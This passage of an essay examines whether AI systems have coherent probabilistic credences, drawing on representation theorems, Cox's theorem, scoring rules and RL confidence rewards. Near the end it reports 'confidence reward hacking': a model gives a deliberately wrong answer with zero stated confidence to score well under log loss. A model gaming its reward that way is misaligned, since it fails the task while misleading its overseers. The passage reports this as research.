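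This also weakens the argument from ordinary action, because whether the controller with two gates was inconsistent depends on how much harm a surge does through each gate. If a surge does 10 units of harm through each open gate, no single credence fits both of the controller's choices. But if it does only 4 units through the second, leaving that gate open to avoid a loss of 1 unit makes sense for any probability up to 0.25. Closing the first gate still requires a probability of at least 0.2, so any credence from 0.2 to 0.25 fits both choices.

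Inferring credences from choices therefore requires restricting the utilities, as Yamin and colleagues do when they compare language models' decisions with the probabilities the models state. For a trained policy, the reward used in training is an obvious candidate for the utilities. The inferred credences are then only as reliable as the assumption that the policy learned to value outcomes in proportion to their reward.

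### Utilities that make any policy optimal

The problem gets much worse if nothing restricts what counts as an outcome. Savage's theorem assigns utilities to outcomes, but whoever applies it decides what the outcomes are. An outcome could be a system's whole history, including everything it observed and did. For any deterministic policy, we could then assign utility 1 to each history in which every action is the one the policy would have taken at that point, and 0 to all other histories. Following the policy would guarantee a utility of 1, the maximum. Even a gate that opened and shut every ten minutes regardless of the water would therefore maximise expected utility.

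This construction doesn't require the policy to have beliefs. The policy earns utility 1 whatever the sea does, so it is optimal under every probability distribution over surges, and its behaviour is not evidence for any particular one. The construction also works without defining utility over whole histories. The single-gate controller observes two water levels and picks an action. If utility may depend on the levels as well as the action, we can assign 1 to the action the controller takes at those levels and 0 to the alternative.

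Assigning utility to whole histories also blocks the usual argument against cyclic preferences. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. She ends up with an apple again and three pennies less. She has wasted her money if her utility depends only on what she ends up holding, but not necessarily if it depends on the history, because she may value the swaps themselves. None of the coherence theorems requires an agent to care only about final outcomes.

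The axioms still constrain an agent that chooses between gambles over whole histories, since those choices could be inconsistent, but a policy only picks actions. The made-up utility function just restates the policy, so it gives no new predictions.

Even if utility depends only on floods, wear and fish, with the harm fixed at 10 for a flood and 1 for a closed gate, an observer can explain any pattern of behaviour by a single gate. She assigns it a credence in a flood above 0.1 at the water levels where it closes and below 0.1 at all others. A gate that closed only in flat calm would therefore count as coherent, with absurd credences. A pattern can fail to fit only if it includes several decisions about the same event at the same water levels, as with the two gates.

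There are good reasons to expect trained policies to act as if they cared about outcomes. Reinforcement learning on the Danish fjord penalises the wrong water level, and a policy that moved the gate for no reason would score badly. But these facts about training don't follow from the representation theorem, so we have to supply them separately. The complete class theorem, a result about policies that no alternative beats in every state, also takes the losses as given.

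### Degrees of belief that break the axioms

The alternative descriptions so far have all used probabilities, but Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) argues that they need not. Preferences that satisfy the axioms fit an agent who has probabilities and maximises expected utility, but they also fit an agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability and who follows a different decision rule. We can rule out the second description only by already assuming that the agent maximises expected utility.

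Suppose an agent's degrees of belief run from 1 to 10, with each probability p replaced by b = 9p + 1. An impossible event gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. Heads and tails on a fair coin each get 5.5, which adds up to 11, but "heads or tails" gets only 10. These degrees of belief are therefore not additive, and dividing them all by 10 wouldn't make them so. If the agent weighs each outcome's utility by (b − 1)/9 instead of by b, she makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser with probabilities p. She is also safe from Dutch books, because she never uses b as a betting price.

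Meacham and Weisberg give a more extreme function of a probability p, 1/(1 − p) − 2, which runs from −1 for impossible events to infinity for certain ones. It violates every probability axiom but ranks events in the same order as p. They use it against an argument by Christensen that was meant to avoid assuming any definite link between credences and choices. Christensen proposed only that someone more confident in B than in A ought to prefer staking a prize on B. Any function that ranks events in the same order as p meets that requirement, so the requirement can't show that credences ought to be probabilities.

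A natural response is that 9p + 1 and p describe the same state of mind on different scales, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. Zynda goes further and holds that the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those shared by every representation that fits her preferences. These include the order of events by likelihood, but not the sizes of the gaps between them. One can still state something like the probability axioms for an ordering. For example, someone who thinks a surge more likely than a merely raised sea must also think "surge or low" more likely than "raised or low".

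Meacham and Weisberg think Zynda's view gives up too much. On that view, it makes sense to call a surge more likely than a calm night, but not to call it much more likely, or to say that one person is more confident of a surge than another. Yet the size of the gap between two likelihoods seems to affect behaviour. For instance, people take longer to choose which of two events to stake a prize on when the events are nearly equally likely.

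The choice of scale matters in practice for neural networks. A network might represent its estimate of a surge as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 for an even chance and negative for anything less likely. Log-odds aren't additive either, but a simple formula turns them back into probabilities, so the network shouldn't be called incoherent just for using them. Its coherence depends on whether one fixed conversion makes the numbers coherent and is consistent with how the rest of the network uses them. The network's choices can't show whether such a conversion exists, because any scale paired with a suitable decision rule would produce the same choices.

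### Being representable and having credences

Meacham and Weisberg deny that a system's choices would reveal its credences, even if one pair of probabilities and utilities fitted those choices best. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless human teller, but it isn't a human teller. In another example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, but he still chooses the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him the credences he had before the blow.

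Meacham and Weisberg reply that the theorem does not show that a mind can't be so cut off from its own behaviour. Ruling this out takes an extra assumption about psychology. That assumption would be a poor one for neural networks. An engineer could easily build a floodgate controller in which one layer holds an accurate estimate of the chance of a surge but has no connection to the gate. The as-if credence implied by the controller's behaviour would then differ from the one implied by its internal state.

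The traditional argument starts from the premise that people's preferences ought to satisfy Savage's axioms and concludes that people ought to have probabilistic credences. Given Savage's theorem, the premise implies only that people ought to be representable as having such credences. The argument also needs the premise that the probabilities and utilities in the representation are the ones people really have.

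Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise has no support if it is read as a factual claim. Real people violate the axioms. Kahneman and Tversky found consistent violations of the sure-thing principle, and many shoppers will cross town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. So nobody has observed the psychology of agents who satisfy the axioms. If the premise is read as a definition, the conclusion is trivial, because anyone who satisfies the axioms has coherent credences by definition and anyone who violates them has no credences to criticise.

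Some defenders fall back on the weaker claim that people ought to act *as if* they had coherent credences. Meacham and Weisberg think this "gives up the game", because acting that way is the same as satisfying the axioms, so the conclusion only restates the premise.

An as-if conclusion can't justify anything, but it can still be useful for prediction. An engineer who wants to know when a gate will close may do well to model it as an expected-utility maximiser, whether or not anything inside it resembles a belief. The factual reading of the premise is also easier to test for trained networks than for people, because researchers can check whether the fitted probabilities correspond to anything in a network's activations.

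### The monk with no preferences

If choices don't fix credences, perhaps an agent could have credences without any preferences. In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who gazes across a valley and believes that Mount Everest is on the other side and that K2 is not. He is indifferent among all things, so there is no point in offering him a bet. They argue that if such a monk is even conceivable, any account that makes preferences part of the concept of a degree of belief is wrong.

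Elliott defends a close tie between credence and preference. He begins from a formula that goes back to Ramsey. Let a bet pay $1 if a proposition is true and nothing otherwise, and let U measure how much an agent values something. Then

credence = (U(bet) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0)).

If the bet's value to her lies two thirds of the way from nothing to $1, her credence is 2/3. The monk values $1, nothing and the bet equally, so the same calculation gives zero divided by zero. Two monks with opposite beliefs about Everest would have identical preferences.

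Elliott accepts all of this. He also thinks it doesn't help to insist that even a monk must prefer an end to suffering over a kick in the shins, because under most decision theories some agents with ordinary preferences also fit more than one set of beliefs, for the same reasons that Savage needed such demanding axioms. He calls this the "non-denominational monk" problem. In his view, the examples refute only the thesis that an agent's preferences at a given moment always determine her credences, and he doubts that many people ever held it. Ramsey took beliefs to be causes of choices, which allows an agent to have a belief that doesn't have its usual effect on her choices.

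Elliott defends a weaker connection. A belief may involve much more than preferences, but its strength is, at least roughly, how much it counts when the agent acts under uncertainty. This also explains why numbers between 0 and 1 are suitable for measuring that strength. The value of the bet always lies between the value of nothing and the value of the prize, and the credence is how far it lies from the first to the second, as a fraction of the distance between them.

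A network that forecasts the sea level and controls nothing is perhaps the closest real case to the monk. It never chooses between options, so Savage's theorem does not apply to it. If Eriksson and Hájek are right, it might have credences anyway, and no argument from preferences would bear on whether they were coherent. On Ramsey's causal view, one could ask how its internal estimates would affect a gate if someone connected them to one. But the answer would depend on the connection as well as on the estimates. A gate built to close at a forecast of two metres and one built to close at three would suggest different credences for the same forecaster.

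Where preferences don't settle an agent's credences, Elliott points to other evidence. David Lewis held that the right interpretation of an agent should make her actions sensible and her beliefs reasonable, given the evidence she has had. The second requirement can justify assigning different beliefs to two monks who have looked across different valleys. It applies naturally to a trained policy, whose evidence consists of its training and its current input. If surges followed a certain pair of water levels on 15% of simulated nights, an interpreter could assign the controller a credence of 0.15 in a surge at those levels, even though a decision to close shows only that its credence is above 0.1. This credence would be coherent with the controller's others, but only because the interpreter chose them all to be reasonable.

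## Cox's theorem: probability without bets or choices

In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox published a derivation of the rules of probability that doesn't rely on bets or preferences. He asked how a numerical scale of plausibility must behave to agree with ordinary logic, and concluded that any such scale is equivalent to probability. In *There are no coherence theorems*, a post about arguments that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, EJT notes that Cox's theorem doesn't mention preferences or strategies that are worse than some alternative. The theorem can therefore apply to a system that is never offered bets. Even the Zen monk would have to be coherent if his plausibilities met Cox's premises.

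### The premises

Later authors have stated the premises in several ways. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, uses five, and four of them are roughly these:

- the plausibility of a proposition, given some information, is a single real number;
- the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and never rises when A becomes more plausible;
- the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B, and it varies continuously and rises strictly with each;
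- logically equivalent propositions are equally plausible, so different routes to an answer must agree.

The fifth concerns how many different plausibilities there are, and its purpose is easier to see after the proof.

The third premise mentions "A given B" because the separate plausibilities of A and B don't determine the plausibility of both together. Heads and tails on one toss are equally plausible, but "heads and heads" is as plausible as heads, while "heads and tails" is impossible. The premise also needs the word "strictly" to rule out someone who treats every conjunction as exactly as plausible as its weaker part. She gives 0.5 to heads on one coin, 0.5 to heads on a second coin given the first, and 0.5 to both. No rescaling turns these numbers into probabilities, because the new value for 0.5 would have to equal its own square. Only 0 and 1 do, so heads would have to be either impossible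 or certain.

The most disputed premise is that a single number can represent how plausible a proposition is. Glenn Shafer, whose rival theory uses separate numbers for belief and doubt, gives the example of someone with no evidence about life around the star Sirius, who may want to give a low number both to there being life and to there being none. Van Horn replies that people are rarely so ignorant, and that one number is the simplest option. Arnborg and Sjödin (2015), in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, allow some propositions to be incomparable in plausibility. They arrive at a set of probability distributions instead of one, but only with an extra assumption for which they admit they have no compelling argument.

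### From associativity to the product and sum rules

Consider the proposition that there will be a storm, a surge and a flood. Let z be the plausibility of a storm, y that of a surge given a storm, and x that of a flood given both. Let F be the function that gives the plausibility of a conjunction. One can combine the storm and the surge first and then add the flood, which gives F(x, F(y, z)). Or one can combine the surge and the flood, given a storm, and then add the storm, which gives F(F(x, y), z). The two routes lead to the same proposition, so

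F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

A function with this property is associative. Multiplication is associative, and so is any operation that becomes multiplication after a change of scale. The mathematician János Aczél proved that a continuous, strictly increasing function of this kind can't be anything else. There must therefore be an increasing function w that rescales the plausibilities so that

w(A and B) = w(A given B) × w(B).

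This is the product rule of probability. On the new scale, certainty is 1 and impossibility is 0.

The product rule doesn't completely determine the scale, because if some numbers obey it, so do their squares, cubes and square roots. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) describes probability as the only consistent extension of logic "up to a constant exponent". The premise about negation fixes the exponent. There must be some plausibility value that a proposition and its negation can share, and Van Horn chooses the power that turns this value into 1/2. He then calculates the plausibility of "B and not A" in two ways. The results agree only if the plausibility of a negation is 1 minus that of the proposition, which gives the sum rule.

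By Cox's theorem, a single increasing function turns all the plausibilities into probabilities. The original numbers need not be probabilities themselves. Dennis Lindley later reached a similar result from scoring rules.

### When a rescaling counts

Suppose a system gives 0.36 to a surge tonight and 0.16 to no surge. These numbers add up to 0.52, but their square roots, 0.6 and 0.4, add up to 1. Suppose the system also gives 0.25 to each side of a fair coin and multiplies to get the values of conjunctions. The power that turns 0.25 into 0.5 is 1/2, so the rescaling used in Van Horn's proof is the square root. The system gives two heads in a row 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, which rescales to the correct probability of 0.25.

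A single pair of numbers is poor evidence for such a conversion, because any two numbers strictly between 0 and 1 can be made to add up to 1 by raising both to some power. The woman who priced rain at 0.4 and no rain at 0.5 could raise both to a power of about 0.87 and get 0.45 and 0.55. The same conversion has to work for all of the system's numbers. If the system gave 0.36 to surge, 0.16 to no surge and 0.5 to each side of the coin, no increasing function could convert them all to probabilities. The function would have to leave 0.5 unchanged for the two sides of the coin to add up to 1. It would then convert 0.36 and 0.16 to numbers below 0.5, which add up to less than 1.

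As with log-odds, the system also has to use the numbers in a way that fits the conversion. If it sells tickets at its raw numbers, it is open to a Dutch book even if their square roots are coherent probabilities. When a chatbot states a number to a user, the English meaning of "36%" fixes the scale. A user who reads that a surge has a 36% chance of happening won't take the square root. Rescaling is therefore a much better defence of a network's internal states than of its stated probabilities.

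Even if a fixed conversion fits the system's behaviour, the system may still not have credences. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* points out that many structures other than belief are coherent, such as one that tracks which sentences would be true in some other possible world. A network that tracks the facts in a novel might assign them coherent values without believing any of them.

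### Halpern's twelve outcomes

The proof assumed that F is associative for all numbers, although the argument about routes covers only plausibilities that actually occur together. Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, shows that this gap matters. He takes twelve possible outcomes, in four groups of three, with these weights:

| Group | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome | Total |
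|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 19 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 19 |

He also multiplies the weights in groups 2, 3 and 4 by very different large factors, which keeps the groups from interfering with one another. The plausibility of an outcome, given a set that contains it, is its share of the set's weight. So far this is an ordinary probability distribution. Halpern's one change is to move a tiny weight δ from the first outcome of group 4 to the second whenever all three outcomes in the group are still possible. Given group 4, the first outcome now has plausibility (3 − δ)/19. But the first two outcomes together still have 5/19, and the first still has 3/5 given that one of those two happens. The product rule would therefore require the first outcome's plausibility given group 4 to be 3/5 × 5/19 = 3/19.

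The altered system still meets the four premises. Plausibilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1, and a smooth, increasing F exists. F can return slightly less than 3/19 for the pair 3/5 and 5/19, because that pair occurs only in group 4. Yet no rescaling gives probabilities. If g were such a rescaling, the first three groups would require

- g(3/5) × g(5/11) = g(3/11);
- g(5/11) × g(11/19) = g(5/19);
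- g(3/11) × g(11/19) = g(3/19).

So g(3/5) × g(5/19) = g(3/19). But group 4 requires the same product to equal g((3 − δ)/19). Then g would have to give two different plausibilities the same value, which an increasing function can't do.

The departure from a rescaled probability distribution in this example is as small as δ. Halpern conjectures that every system meeting the original premises is in some sense close to such a distribution, though he leaves open what "close" should mean.

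### Making the domain rich enough

The repairs add enough propositions, or enough different plausibilities, to make the missing combinations occur. Arnborg and Sjödin assume that any plausibility found in one part of a system can also be introduced elsewhere, by dividing an existing event into new subcases. Suppose we divide the first outcome of Halpern's group 2 by asking a further question, whose answer is "yes" with plausibility 3/5. Given group 2, the plausibility of that outcome together with a "yes" is then (3 − δ)/19 when calculated one way and 3/19 when calculated the other. The question therefore can't be added to Halpern's system, which Arnborg and Sjödin would count as a basic shortcoming. Together with their other assumptions, this assumption restores Cox's result for systems with finitely many plausibility values. The result fails for infinitely many values, and they respond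 by allowing infinitesimal probabilities.

Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof of Cox's theorem in 1994 by assuming that, for any three numbers from 0 to 1, there are nested events with plausibilities as close to them as one likes, which requires infinitely many events. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, object that such a theorem doesn't cover the roll of two dice. They assume instead that a system must be able to describe the same events happening again.

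Van Horn asks for a dense range of plausibilities across all the information one might have, rather than within a single problem. He adapts an example from Paul Snow, in which a point lies on the edge of a right-angled triangle. The plausibility that it lies on the vertical side varies smoothly with the triangle's shape, although the proposition stays the same. He thinks rules of reasoning that worked for only one problem would have little value. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern proves a version of the theorem in which one plausibility function covers many finite problems, and another that adds irrelevant events such as coin tosses. He still finds the assumptions behind all the repairs strong and arguably unnatural.

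These assumptions are reasonable for a chatbot, since anyone can add a coin toss to a question and ask again, but not for a floodgate controller, which distinguishes only the situations its inputs can describe.

### What a trained network's architecture guarantees

Little in a language model's architecture makes it meet the premises of Cox's theorem. "The sea will rise and the gate will stay open" and "The gate will stay open and the sea will rise" are different sequences of tokens, and the network processes them in separate runs. Training may bring the model's confidence in the two sentences close together, but nothing forces it to be equal. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that rewording changed a model's confidence. Treating all logically equivalent statements alike is harder still, because no known method can quickly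 check whether any two long formulas are equivalent. A reasoner with limited time is therefore likely to miss some equivalences, however it was built.

The architecture also doesn't supply one number per proposition. Output probabilities, stated probabilities and internal states can rank the same answers differently. Davis (2013), in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, raised a similar doubt about people. Experimental participants will give a number when asked, but it may have little to do with their prior state of mind, and asking in a different way will produce a different number.

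No rescaling can repair some violations of the premise about negation. Suppose a chatbot gives 0.7 to both a surge and a home win, but 0.3 to no surge and 0.2 to no home win. The plausibility of a negation then depends on something besides the plausibility of the proposition. Rescaling also cannot repair a chatbot's greater confidence in "surge and flood" than in "surge", because every increasing rescaling preserves the order. Matta and colleagues test for this second kind of violation, and also for whether confidences add up to 1. A system whose numbers were squared probabilities would fail only the addition test.

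Some networks meet the premises by design. Suppose a forecasting network's final layer divides a total of 1 among a low sea, a raised sea and a surge, and an engineer adds two of the outputs to get the probability of "raised or surge". The results are coherent. The floodgate controller does not meet even the first premise, because it stores at most estimates of long-run reward, and a reward estimate has no negation.

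### A norm for reasoners

A defender of Cox can reply that the premises are norms for reasoning, and that a network that violates them reasons badly. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who built an approach to statistics on Cox's theorem, presented its premises as requirements for an imaginary robot that reasons sensibly. A designer who accepts them has a good reason to build the robot to use probabilities. Matta and colleagues similarly call a coherent credence function "a normative reference object" and don't assume that any model has one.

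On this reading, the theorem doesn't predict what training will produce. It also doesn't identify a penalty for violating the norm, whereas a Dutch book identifies a possible loss. Cox's theorem shows only that a system whose plausibilities can't be rescaled into probabilities must break one of the premises. If a chatbot answers two wordings of the same question differently and still earns a high reward, the theorem doesn't imply that further training will change its answers.

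It is also unclear which networks the norm covers. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational, which means not being subject to rational norms at all. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, while an internal state of a model trained only to predict text is defective only if it leads to bad predictions. Such a model might predict well using a false but simple picture of the world. On their account, it may have no beliefs for coherence norms to govern, even if it represents the world. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for the model's internal states, and so give it beliefs. A chatbot trained on correct answers is a candidate for Cox's norm by this test. The floodgate controller probably isn't, because its training rewards water levels rather than true representations.

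The norm places few constraints on the networks it covers. Davis considers a conclusion and six pieces of evidence, which give 64 possible combinations, including no evidence at all. The axioms allow any probability between 0 and 1 for the conclusion given each combination. He also imagines showing people photographs of Catholic priests, all of them men, and asking how likely it is that every priest is male. Someone who treated each priest's sex as an independent coin toss would learn nothing from the photographs about the priests not yet shown. That assumption would be absurd for priests and about right for babies born in Brazil, but it is coherent in both cases.

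## Scoring rules, training losses and undominated policies

A floodgate controller never places bets, but training gives it a score, as it does nearly every other AI system. Perhaps that score can replace the hostile bettor in the Dutch book argument. Bruno de Finetti moved from bets to scores. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, he worried that people who post prices would adjust them to suit the opponent they expected. His second criterion of coherence involves no opponent. A forecaster states her forecasts, and a formula assigns them a penalty based on the outcome. Her forecasts are incoherent if some other set would have received a lower penalty whatever the outcome. De Finetti proved that the betting and scoring criteria rule out exactly the same forecasts.

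### A forecast that does better whatever happens

De Finetti's formula is now known as the Brier score, after a meteorologist who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. For each event, take the gap between the forecast and the truth (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and square it, then add up the squares. The woman who priced rain at 0.4 and no rain at 0.5 does worse than a coherent rival in both kinds of weather:

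| Forecast for rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

Philosophers say that the second forecast accuracy-dominates the first. We can see why every incoherent forecast has such a rival by plotting forecasts as points, with the number for rain on one axis and the number for no rain on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. The penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the actual outcome. Moving from (0.4, 0.5) to the nearest point on the line, (0.45, 0.55), brings the forecast closer to both outcomes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the penalty falls in either case by the squared length of the move, 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

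Since the reduction in penalty from becoming coherent depends on the square of the distance, slight incoherence adds very little to the penalty. Inaccuracy adds much more. For example, a coherent forecast of 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain receives a penalty of 1.62 if it rains, compared with 0.61 for the incoherent one. When training lowers the Brier penalty, making forecasts more accurate therefore usually helps more than making them more coherent.

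### Which scores favour probabilities

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) extends the result to every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule. Under a strictly proper rule, a person minimises her expected penalty only by reporting her actual credence. Someone with credence 0.6 in an event expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome instead of its square, the figures would be 0.48 and 0.47. She would then do better to exaggerate, so the absolute difference is not a proper score.

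They prove that every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty in every possible case, and that no coherent forecast has an alternative that does at least as well in every case. The proof follows the drawing but replaces squared distance with other measures of divergence. Schervish and colleagues show that if the penalty is discontinuous, an incoherent forecast may have no coherent alternative that dominates it, although a random choice between forecasts can still dominate it.

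In 1982 the statistician Dennis Lindley asked what follows without assuming that the score is proper. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, sets out his assumptions. The penalties for separate propositions add up and vary smoothly, and there is one best number for a certain truth and another for a certain falsehood. Let f₁(x) be the penalty for stating x when the proposition is true, and f₀(x) the penalty when it is false. If no rival dominates a set of numbers, Lindley's theorem says that the following formula turns them into coherent probabilities, where the dashes stand for rates of change:

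P(x) = f₀′(x) / (f₀′(x) − f₁′(x)).

For the Brier score, P(x) is x. Cubing the gaps between forecast and outcome instead of squaring them gives x² / (x² + (1 − x)²), which turns 0.414 into 1/3. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three possible outcomes 0.414. Her numbers add up to 1.24, but her penalty under the cubic score is 0.343 whichever outcome occurs. The coherent forecast of 1/3 for each gets a penalty of 0.370, so her incoherent forecast dominates it. Lindley's theorem, like Cox's, yields probabilities only up to a rescaling.

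In *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, Norton (2017) concludes that the accuracy argument is circular. Changing the exponent in the Brier score from 2 to 2.01 undoes the proof, so he thinks the result depends mostly on choosing a score that suits probabilities. He also shows that the Brier score can reward people for hiding their incoherence. If the woman's real credences are 0.4 and 0.5, which are incoherent, and she weights the two possible penalties by them, she expects to do best by reporting 0.444 and 0.556, which are coherent.

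Norton's objection is serious if the argument is meant to show what credences ought to be. It matters less for predicting what training will produce, because developers have already chosen a score, whether or not philosophers can justify it, and we can check whether that score is strictly proper. But his second point applies directly to trained systems, because even a strictly proper score is applied to a system's reports rather than to its credences.

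### Next-token loss as a betting game

The usual penalty in the first stage of training a language model is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Log loss can be translated exactly into gambling terms, an idea that goes back to work by J. L. Kelly in 1956.

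The Georgia Tech lecture notes *Log-Optimality, Kelly Betting, and Universal Portfolios* (2026) derive it for a horse race. A bettor divides all her money among the horses, loses her stakes on the losers and collects at the track's odds on the winner. *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences* applies the same idea to a gambler who bets on the next symbol in a sequence. Suppose there are four possible tokens and the house pays four times the stake on the one that occurs. A network that starts with £1 and puts half of it on the right token then has £2. If it puts a tenth of that on the next right token, it is left with £0.80.

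Each round multiplies the money by the odds times the share staked on the token that occurred. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

growth in log wealth = log of the odds − log loss.

Every gambler faces the same odds, so if two networks bet on the same text, the one with the lower total log loss ends up richer. The best long-run strategy is to stake money in proportion to the true probabilities, whatever the odds. If the odds express a market's probabilities, the gambler's wealth tends to grow when her probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. *KellyBench* (2026) uses this result to motivate a test of AI systems on betting.

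So although nobody offers a chatbot wagers during this stage, its training has the same arithmetic as a long series of bets. In Kelly's game the odds are fixed and the network chooses the stakes, whereas the victim of a Dutch book posts prices for an opponent to exploit. Nobody is therefore looking for a combination of the network's probabilities that would guarantee a loss.

### Where the sum to 1 comes from

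Log loss depends only on the number given to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster free to state any numbers would give 1 to both rain and no rain. Her penalty would be zero either way, and she would beat everyone who gave either outcome less than 1. Pettigrew points this out in *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* and concludes that the score suits only someone who already has another reason to use probabilities.

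A language model's next-token probabilities are additive because of its final layer, not because of the training loss. The final layer computes a raw score for each token, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so the network can raise one token's probability only by lowering others. If an engineer removed the division, capped each output at 1 and kept the same loss, training would reward the network for giving 1 to every token.

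Pettigrew repairs the score by adding the sum of the stated numbers to the penalty. Giving 1 to both rain and no rain then has a penalty of 0 + 2 = 2, while giving 0.5 to each has a penalty of 0.69 + 1 = 1.69. Under this score, any set of numbers for mutually exclusive outcomes that doesn't add up to 1 gets a higher penalty than the same numbers divided by their total. For a network that normalises its outputs, the extra term always equals 1, so adding it would change nothing.

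Some networks have a separate yes-or-no output for each event. Developers can score each output x by −log(x) if the event happens and −log(1 − x) if it doesn't. This version of log loss is strictly proper, so the theorem of Predd and colleagues applies. Suppose a sea-level network has separate outputs for "raised", "surge" and "raised or surge". Its architecture doesn't make the third equal the sum of the other two. The pressure towards coherence comes from the loss, because whenever the third output differs from that sum, some coherent set of outputs would have a lower loss whatever the sea did.

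### Related questions in separate contexts

The dominance theorem concerns the total penalty over a set of related events. Next-token training adds up penalties for tokens, which are not propositions. A network trained on a match report may be scored on the word "won", but it is rarely also scored on whether the side would win or draw. If the training data included all the related questions about the same matches, a network with incoherent answers would have a higher total loss than some coherent alternative. Even then, the reduction in loss from becoming coherent might be tiny compared with the reduction from learning more about football.

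An experiment by Damani and colleagues suggests how coherence can arise as a by-product of training. They trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. They then sampled several answers to each question, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Since only one answer could be right, the total should not exceed 1. On the kind of question used in training, the totals clustered tightly around 1.

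The reward has no term for the total of the model's stated confidences in incompatible answers. But that total can't exceed 1 if each confidence matches the answer's chance of being right. On unfamiliar question sets the totals did exceed 1, though by less than those of a model trained on correctness alone. So the coherence depended on accurate confidences, and weakened where they became less accurate.

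### Rewards for correct answers alone

The standard reward for reasoning models, which counts only correctness, affects output probabilities and stated probabilities differently.

Suppose that, given a model's evidence, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. If the model gives the two answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 60% of the time. Expected reward is therefore highest when the model outputs A with probability 1, although A is far from certain. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise says that the reward measures accuracy, which is not a proper score, and that the resulting model should be overconfident.

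Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, stating that the best policy under this reward puts all its probability on one correct response. That is slightly too strong, because a policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns just as much, as long as it puts none on wrong ones. They also trained the model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with this kind of reward, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. On a competition test, its overconfidence, measured as the average amount by which confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

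Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the correctness reward only weakly proper for stated confidence in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The reward is the same whatever number the model states, so every number, including the honest one, is an optimal report. Damani and colleagues' model trained on correctness alone correctly answered 63% of questions that required combining several documents. Its calibration error and average Brier penalty were both 0.37, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed complete certainty would get the same three results. With the Brier term in the reward, calibration error was 0.03 and accuracy was 62.1%.

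A model trained only with a Brier penalty can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Adding a reward for correctness removes this incentive with the Brier penalty, but not always with log loss. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly states p, its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), so its expected total reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. With log loss instead, an honest answer with an even chance of being right gets 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and report that it can occur on practical datasets.

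Ma and colleagues also found that adding the Brier term lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on competition mathematics. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the changes that improve its accuracy conflict with those that improve its calibration. They recommend rewarding the answer and the stated confidence separately. Damani and colleagues' proof concerns the best possible policy, so it doesn't rule out such a conflict during training.

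A proper reward for confidence can be seen as a set of bets like those a bookmaker offers. In a quiz with threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and passing earns 0, so answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above t. Ghosh and colleagues used a t of 2/3 in their test of small Qwen models. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward scheme that never favours dishonest confidence or deliberate mistakes is a weighted mixture of such quizzes, apart from constant rewards for right and wrong answers. Stating a confidence of 0.7 then amounts to answering in all the quizzes with thresholds below 0.7 and passing in the others.

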